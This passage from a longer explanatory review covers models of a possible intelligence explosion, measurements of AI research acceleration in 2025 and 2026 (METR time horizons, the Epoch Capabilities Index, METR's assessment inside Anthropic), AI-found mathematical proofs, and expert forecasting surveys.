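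The second objection is that training a leading model takes months, which would limit the pace whatever $r$ is if each generation can only build a slightly better successor. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could let them train a model in a third of the time and still use computing power ten times as efficiently. Developers can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion, not prevent one.

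The third objection is that AI may not be able to do all of the work. The tasks left to people would then limit the pace of research, just as they can limit economic output. A commonly suggested example is judging which ideas are worth trying. Until AI can do everything, people could at least spend all their time on the tasks that remain. But for research to keep accelerating, AI has to keep taking over more of those tasks.

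Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could produce a "growth spurt" that stops if it helps with some tasks much more than others. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needs any computing power, the other still uses half of the original amount, so total efficiency doubles and then stops rising. The step that AI can improve may also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs on the chips already gets 50% of what the hardware can deliver, AI can at most double its performance. The biggest early gains will probably come in work like this, where a computer can quickly check whether a change helped. To people inside a company, the start of such a spurt would look much like the start of an explosion.

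*Lossy self-improvement* makes the sceptical case more generally. It accepts that models will become central to AI development and expects momentous changes within a few years, but predicts that adding agents and computing power will bring more and more waste and repetition. Economists model this by giving research effort an exponent below 1, so that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time less than doubles what they discover. An estimate of $r$ from historical data already accounts for some of this waste, but it may still be too high for a workforce of millions of copies of the same model, which are likely to have similar ideas.

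### From Davidson's 2023 model to networks of research

Davidson had already built an early formal model of takeoff for the 2023 report on takeoff speeds, and it allows hardware to grow. The model multiplies spending on AI, chip performance per dollar and the efficiency of algorithms to get "effective compute". The more effective compute a developer has, the more tasks AI can do. Automating those tasks raises output and speeds up research on chips and software, which adds more effective compute.

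The time AI takes to go from doing the first 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them depends heavily on how much more effective compute the full set requires. If it requires 10,000 times as much, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the transition takes four years, or less if AI speeds up that growth. Nobody knew the true gap, so Davidson ran the model with many combinations of guesses. A reader's summary in the forum discussion *the ai explosion might never happen* gives a median of 2.9 years, with 80% of the probability between 0.8 and 12.5 years. These estimates are dated, since Davidson chose the inputs before AI agents could do much programming, but they show how uncertain such a model's forecasts were from the start.

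The newer model, from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), treats research as a network of sectors in which progress in one can raise the productivity of the others. Better chips help software research, for instance, and better software helps people design chips. This technological feedback loop runs alongside an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

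For the mathematics, imagine a table with a row and a column for each sector. Each entry is the percentage by which progress in the row's sector speeds up when the level of technology in the column's sector rises by 1%. With invented numbers, a two-sector table might look like this:

| | Software 1% better | Chips 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in software speeds up by | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Progress in chips speeds up by | 0.5% | 0.6% |

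Neither sector could sustain an acceleration alone, because a technology's growth rate rises only if making it 1% better makes it improve more than 1% faster. But if both sectors get 1% better, each improves 1.1% faster, and growth accelerates. If the links between them were 0.3% instead of 0.5%, each would improve only 0.9% faster, and growth would slow. For a table of any size, growth accelerates when the largest eigenvalue (1.1 here) exceeds 1.

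In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and just 5% of the research in other sectors. The equations reach infinity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. The simulation starts with software research already automated, so it doesn't show when or whether that will happen.

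If $r$ for software is below 1, larger loops in the network could still drive an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion in software alone from one that also needs better chip technology and one that needs more chip production as well. According to the paper, the loop that includes all three would very likely accelerate eventually. Chip research has also had high returns. Davidson earlier estimated that the cost of computing halved five to seven times for every doubling of total research spending, though that may be too high. The larger loops take much longer to complete because people have to build factories and machines, so an explosion that depended on them would give more warning.

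### Growth without a vertical asymptote

In the simplest model with $r = 2$, the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date at which it reaches infinity. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this asymptote depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, improvement happens in steps. AI helps design a new model, but that model can't help with the next one until developers have trained it. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

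If each loop takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into any finite period. Each loop adds a finite amount, so there can be no asymptote, however large the improvements get. An asymptote requires the time per loop to shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many loops take a finite total time. The total gain must also not level off at some maximum. If both conditions hold, very small gains per loop are enough.

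| Time for each loop | Gain in each loop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| always 12 months | doubles | exponential growth |
| always 12 months | squares (10, 100, 10,000, ...) | faster than exponential, no asymptote |
| 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4, ... months | doubles | faster than exponential, no asymptote |
| 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75, ... months | adds 1 | asymptote after 24 months |

The third row has no asymptote because the sum 12 + 6 + 4 + 3 + ... grows without limit, although very slowly. A thousand loops would take about seven and a half years. In the last row, the loop times add up to 24 months, so even adding 1 per loop takes the total past every finite number by then.

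*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes an older example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the computers they improve. Each time they double the computers' speed, they also think twice as fast and need half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many doublings take four years in total. Here the generation time does shrink towards zero. In practice it would stop shrinking, because factories can only make new chips so quickly. Training runs that get shorter with each generation would also stop shrinking at some point.

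Most of the earlier models assume that the speed of progress is proportional to the current level of AI raised to some power. (This power is $2 - 1/r$ in Eth and Davidson's terms, not $r$.) Under that assumption, all growth faster than exponential ends in an asymptote. Ord finds a narrow range of other continuous equations that give faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote, and shows that such growth is the normal case when progress happens in discrete steps.

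The result makes a literal singularity less likely, but it does little to rule out a sudden takeoff. In the second row of the table, AI improves a thousandfold between the end of the first year and the end of the third, then ten-thousandfold in the fourth year.

How sudden a takeoff would be depends on how many loops AI developers complete before the generation time stops shrinking, and on how much each loop adds. Ord also points out that models like Eth and Davidson's describe cheaper AI labour more than smarter AI, so they may understate what happens if AI research also makes AI more intelligent.

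### How strong is the loop today?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the best current data imply the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam still expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

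Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, sums up the case in four points. AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in AI capability speeds up research by less than the last. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Finally, there was no sign yet that progress had accelerated, which has to be checked by measurement.

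Naam illustrates the argument with the model of Cunningham and colleagues, whose own estimate is much closer to the threshold. In their model, AI progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computers if

$$r \times e \times c > 1$$

Here $r$ again stands for the returns to research, $e$ for how much a gain in AI capability adds to research effort, and $c$ for how much a gain in software efficiency adds to capability. Their product is the strength of the loop. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. With their values for $r$ and $c$, each extra ECI point has to make AI research 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself, because doubling the total research effort adds about five points, which must then double the productivity of research. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the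 actual figure has been about 9% per point since AI coding agents appeared.

A loop with a strength below 1 still speeds up growth. If the strength is 0.6, a gain from more staff or computers leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on. In the long run, growth is $1/(1-0.6)$, or 2.5, times as fast as it would be without the loop. The table compares the two estimates. Its last row assumes, for comparison, that Naam's whole gap lies in $e$.

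| | Extra research productivity per ECI point | Effect of a model 10 points better | Strength of the loop | Long-run speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to sustain itself | 15% | 4 times | 1 | no limit |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 9% | 2.4 times | 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| Naam | about 1.5% to 3% | 1.15 to 1.3 times | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.25 times |

The two sides agree that the loop cannot sustain itself at present, but they disagree widely about how much it already matters. Both numbers are uncertain. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the nine economists behind the higher number called their calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. All nine write in their paper that the effect of each extra point seems to have been growing.

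Most of the disagreement is about $e$. Naam's first two points, about short tasks and shrinking benefits, are reasons to think it is low and will stay low. Smith also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects it to jump. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very quickly because computers can check the answers and AI can practise thousands of times. The comparison works better for making code run faster than for finding a new network design, because testing a design may take a large training run.

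Naam's third point, about resources, concerns $r$ and how heavily research depends on computers. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a similar argument, which Smith also summarises. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. That alone doesn't rule out an explosion, because ideas get harder to find in every column of the first table, including the one where $r$ is 2. The outcome depends on how much harder they get to find.

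Davidson and colleagues get an explosion within six years, while Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop is still too weak to cause one. Basil Halperin worked on both papers, which share much of their mathematics. Their results are compatible because the first paper assumes full automation of software research, while the second measures how much AI helps human researchers now. As long as people remain a bottleneck, $e$ is limited by what they can do. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the research workforce. If computing power for experiments is not a bottleneck, $e \times c$ is then 1, and the strength of the loop is $r$.

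A gap of five or ten times today is therefore a poor guide to what happens after full automation, because automation could close most of it. Naam would then have to argue that $r$ is below 1, or that experiments would slow the AI researchers down. Both are reasonable, given that Eth and Davidson's own range for $r$ with fixed hardware starts at 0.5. An explosion might also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms, where computers can check the results, while the broader abilities that matter to the economy improve more slowly for lack of data.

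## Measurements of the pace of AI progress in 2025 and 2026

Two long-running scales of AI capability have risen faster since 2024 than before: METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Neither scale measures how much of the rise came from AI helping with the research, so METR has also run trials with programmers and spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

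### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They gathered 170 tasks, nearly all in software, from a multiple-choice question that takes 3 seconds to projects that take many hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the average time of those who succeeded became the length of the task. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. For each model, the team fitted the curve

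$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a $\beta$ of 0.86, a model succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 20% of 5-hour tasks and 6% of 25-hour tasks. Real models had roughly this profile, since their horizons at 80% success were between a sixth and a quarter as long as their horizons at 50%.

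The last step is to plot the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fit a straight line. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used 228 tasks, reports a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the longest time horizon in early 2026 was 12 hours, close to the most that METR could measure, so METR added harder tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

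A simple calculation gives a slower rate. The best model of March 2025 had a horizon of about one hour, and November 2026 came 20 months later:

$$\log_2 27 \approx 4.75 \text{ doublings}, \qquad \frac{20}{4.75} \approx 4.2 \text{ months per doubling}$$

A doubling every 4.2 months means sevenfold growth in a year, and one every 3.6 months means tenfold. The first figure is calculated from only the first and last models, whereas the second is METR's slope, which depends on all the models in the fit. Any single horizon estimate is very uncertain. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model of March 2025, at 60 minutes, with a margin of error from 32 to 106 minutes. A line that doubles every 3.6 months grows 47-fold in 20 months. If it ends at 27 hours, it started at about 34 minutes, which is within that margin. METR also changed its tasks between the two dates, in January, and the doubling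 time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 as a result.

The slope is more reliable than the horizons. If the sampled tasks are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope barely changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short and the slope wrong too.

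The same proportional increase in time horizon also doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 models. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through most of the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so the 89-day doubling time since 2024 probably overstates how fast they were improving at the start of that period. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

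AI models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two open-ended tasks from METR's November update. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models by reinforcement learning wherever a computer can check the answer, but a choice of research direction is much harder to check. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance also drops substantially when somebody judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

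A 27-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can replace 27 hours of an employee's work. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI's success rate matched the rate predicted from the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, a maintainer might finish a 27-hour task in 1.5 to 5.4 hours.

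Data from real work inside AI companies look far less impressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own staff's tasks with an extrapolation of METR's chart. The extrapolation gave September's best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. But the extrapolation was too high, because METR's 27 hours is a horizon at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is still about five times shorter, it is about 5.4 hours, and the gap shrinks to about 27-fold for OpenAI and 36-fold for Google. Part of the remaining gap may come from real tasks that are impossible or badly specified. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length can't be done, no model will ever reach 80%. Still, a gap this large is good evidence that time horizons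 exaggerate what AI can do reliably in ordinary research work.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark works as a measure only for a while. At first every model scores close to zero, and a few years later they all score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, worked out how to join benchmarks into the scale that became the ECI. Their model gives each AI system a capability $C$, and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a steepness $a$, and predicts the score as

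$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, a system scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 88% when its capability is two units higher, and 99.3% when it is five units higher. Beyond that, the benchmark can barely measure further progress and a harder one is needed. Results from systems that have taken both tests place both on the same scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale covers more kinds of work than time horizons do, but nobody can convert its points into hours or money.

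In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. At the trend rate, a five-point gain takes about four months.

The November models are also above the trend as a whole. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with 150 points, and fifteen months at 14 points a year would have brought the best score to 167.5. Fable 5.2 is six or seven points above that, or between five and six months early. This estimate is rough because it assumes that GPT-5 was itself on the trend. The pace since GPT-5 has been about 19 points a year, which would be a noticeable acceleration if it lasts. But a lead of five to six months is far less than the ten years of progress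 that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity.

The trend of 14 points a year was already faster than what came before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted later results. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best fit was two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

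The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on that kind of work. Epoch AI also had only a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Several smoothly accelerating curves fitted almost as well as the pair of lines, so the data don't show whether AI took a small jump in 2024 or sped up more gradually.

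### Trials with programmers

A randomised trial is the cleanest way to find out whether AI speeds up an individual's work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first such trial, in which 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks in software they knew well, with AI randomly allowed on some tasks and forbidden on the others. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

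METR repeated the trial with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. A good comparison had become hard to make because some programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and the speed-up was probably larger than measured. METR treated the results as weak evidence and began redesigning the study.

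The first trial is now useful mainly as a warning about self-reports, because the programmers were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower. It provides little evidence about the tools of late 2026. Trials of this kind cannot show how fast a company's models improve, because that also depends on computing power and which ideas people choose to test.

### Inside Anthropic

For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small METR team worked inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, putting in roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not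 ask to try the models themselves.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main figures.

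| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost two years of progress in one. The 95% interval makes this estimate look more certain than it is because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from varying the assumed difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have been too low, which would make later progress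 look faster. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including the competitors would hide some of its progress.

The data are also compatible with a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could show a single step up when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new family of models, with no other change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) The unreleased models rule out that explanation because they continue along the steeper line. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replots METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later acceleration look larger.

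METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7. That is higher than Naam's estimate of the feedback loop's effect, even in the long run. However, the 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas.

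In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight, and the first programmer trial suggests it was right to do so. Even if the answers were accurate, a researcher who writes an experiment 12 times faster may still wait as long for a training run to finish.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) cites METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

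Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. It said the material could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. During the period, Anthropic offered a job to one member of METR's team, who declined it, and METR had a colleague review that person's work.

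In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. A separate METR report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

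### Google, OpenAI and the share of work that AI does

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

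A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true. If AI research gets harder over time, a company may need increasing help from AI to keep the same pace. AI's contribution may also have grown between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, though in both cases outsiders depend on what Google chose to publish.

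Anthropic reports that AI does 26% of the company's research work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its staff were writing more code and running more experiments, but the company did not expect overall progress to increase as much, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

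A rise from 1% to 26% looks explosive, but its effect on speed is limited. Suppose that 26% of the work stops taking any human time and the rest takes as long as before. Researchers can then do

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as much. As with economic output, most of the benefit comes late, when AI does nearly everything. AI can also speed up the work that people still do, which this calculation leaves out. On the other hand, companies probably hand over the easiest work first. Such a share is a good early sign of automation, but Google's code changes and Anthropic's research work are different units, and neither company's figure measures how fast its models improve.

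### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

In September 2026 AI began to solve famous mathematical problems, and it had solved several within three months. Most people probably saw this as the most sudden event in recent AI history.

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which a foundation offers a million-dollar prize. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

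OpenAI released hundreds of results on 6 October. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes two of the most important. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is as hard as solving the hardest puzzles in a very large class. The other shows that randomness does not let computers with very little memory solve any more problems than they could without it.

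Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on 18 October, and a computer-checkable version was ready the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. An internal Anthropic model had found the main algorithm ten days earlier without human input.

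On 20 November, Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Also on 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with a lot of help from AI, that fluids can reach infinite speeds with no outside force.

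The number of famous problems solved by AI went from almost none to several in one season. The general indices had no comparable jump. The November models were about half a year ahead of the ECI trend, and the task time horizons METR measures kept doubling every few months. Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks had sped up with the first reasoning models in late 2024, nearly two years before these proofs.

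A threshold can explain much of the difference. A long proof fails if any step is false, so a model that improves steadily can start to succeed abruptly, as on other tasks with many steps. The amount of work also matters. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do about 100 years of work in total. Few benchmarks allow anything like that, so a company that spends far more on one problem can get a startling result from a model whose scores are only a little better. Progress looked even more abrupt because OpenAI held back hundreds of results and published them on one day.

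The absence of a break in the ECI is good evidence against a large jump in AI's general ability in 2026, but much weaker evidence about its ability to do research mathematics. When the best models already score close to full marks on most tests, a large advance on the hardest problems barely changes their average score. The time horizons have a similar limit, because nobody can time people on a problem that people have failed to solve for 167 years.

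## Surveys of experts and forecasts that have been scored

The best-known forecasters of the 1960s expected human-level AI decades too early. Since 2016, groups of forecasters have more often underestimated the pace of progress. Their forecasts were about right or too slow for most test scores, and much too slow for mathematics and AI companies' revenue. They expected progress too soon on a few tasks, such as folding laundry, and overestimated how much the public would worry. Famous people who make bold predictions still tend to pick dates that are too early. Nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of a sudden takeoff, because most of the predicted dates have not arrived.

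### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the best-known series of surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with 2016. The respondents had recently published at leading AI conferences or journals. Some of them estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated the same for every occupation. The team averaged the respondents' probabilities and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

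| Round | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two dates should be close together, because an occupation is made up of tasks. A 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, attributes the gap to the time it takes to deploy AI in the economy. But Grace and colleagues told both groups to think about "feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The order of the questions may explain it. Before giving a date for all jobs, the occupations group estimated dates for surgeons and three other jobs, and had to think of a job that would be among the last that could be automated, which probably brought hard cases to mind.

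Smaller changes in wording also matter. When people were asked for the year in which the chance of AI doing every task would reach 50%, their answers averaged 17 years away, but when they were asked for the chance by certain fixed years, their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which took place before and after ChatGPT's release. Still, both rounds used the same mix of wordings, so the shift is more trustworthy than the date from either round.

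Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers contacted in 2023 took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Critics suspect that people worried about AI were more likely to answer. But respondents who had hardly ever thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, 5%, as the whole group. The team did find that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia answered less often and expected human-level AI sooner, so the average date may be slightly too late.

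The most direct evidence on whether progress will be sudden comes from three questions about what would follow human-level AI. In the first, Grace and colleagues described a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent thought there was an "even chance" that this argument is broadly correct. The median estimate for the chance of a dramatic rise in the pace of technology was 20% within two years of human-level AI and 80% within thirty. For AI vastly better than people at every profession, it was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. So the typical researcher considered an intelligence explosion a serious possibility but did not expect one. All these medians were the same in 2016 except the last, which was 50%, even though the expected date of human-level AI moved 14 years earlier over the next seven years of progress.

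These results are now old. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024 but had not published the results by late October 2025, and the 2026 review still gives 2047 as the latest figure from a large survey. Newer surveys have covered other questions. In one described by Tech Brew (2025), 51% of researchers agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AI that matches people at most tasks, but the survey had no question about when. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers another, in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

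The newest dates from a broad group come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. It includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and "superforecasters", who have proved unusually accurate at forecasting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results for April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these figures gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall 50% point falls in the late 2050s. That is later than the researchers' 2047, although the panel's definition of AGI excludes physical work and should therefore be easier to meet.

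### How the survey answers turned out

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander checked the first two rounds against events. He looked at 32 specific milestones. The 2016 respondents had dated six of them too early and six too late, which suggests no bias in either direction. They correctly predicted that AI would be able to write a high-school history essay in 2023.

The 2022 respondents' forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones arrived sooner than they expected and none arrived later. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. ChatGPT met five of the milestones about three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. Three others had happened before the survey began, which means many respondents were not keeping up with parts of their own field.

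However, the score of nine to zero exaggerates the bias. Alexander did the scoring in 2023, and the earliest date the 2022 group gave for any milestone was 2024, so none could have been late yet. The number of early arrivals is better evidence. If each of the 32 milestones had a 10% chance of arriving so soon, we would expect about three early arrivals, but there were nine.

Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable rather than a particular date. Someone who always thinks a medium-hard problem is six years away will predict 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. Between the two survey rounds, the expected date for the typical milestone moved three years later, half the six-year shift that this habit alone would produce. The same habit made forecasters look too optimistic in the 1960s and too pessimistic in 2022, when the milestones were months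 away.

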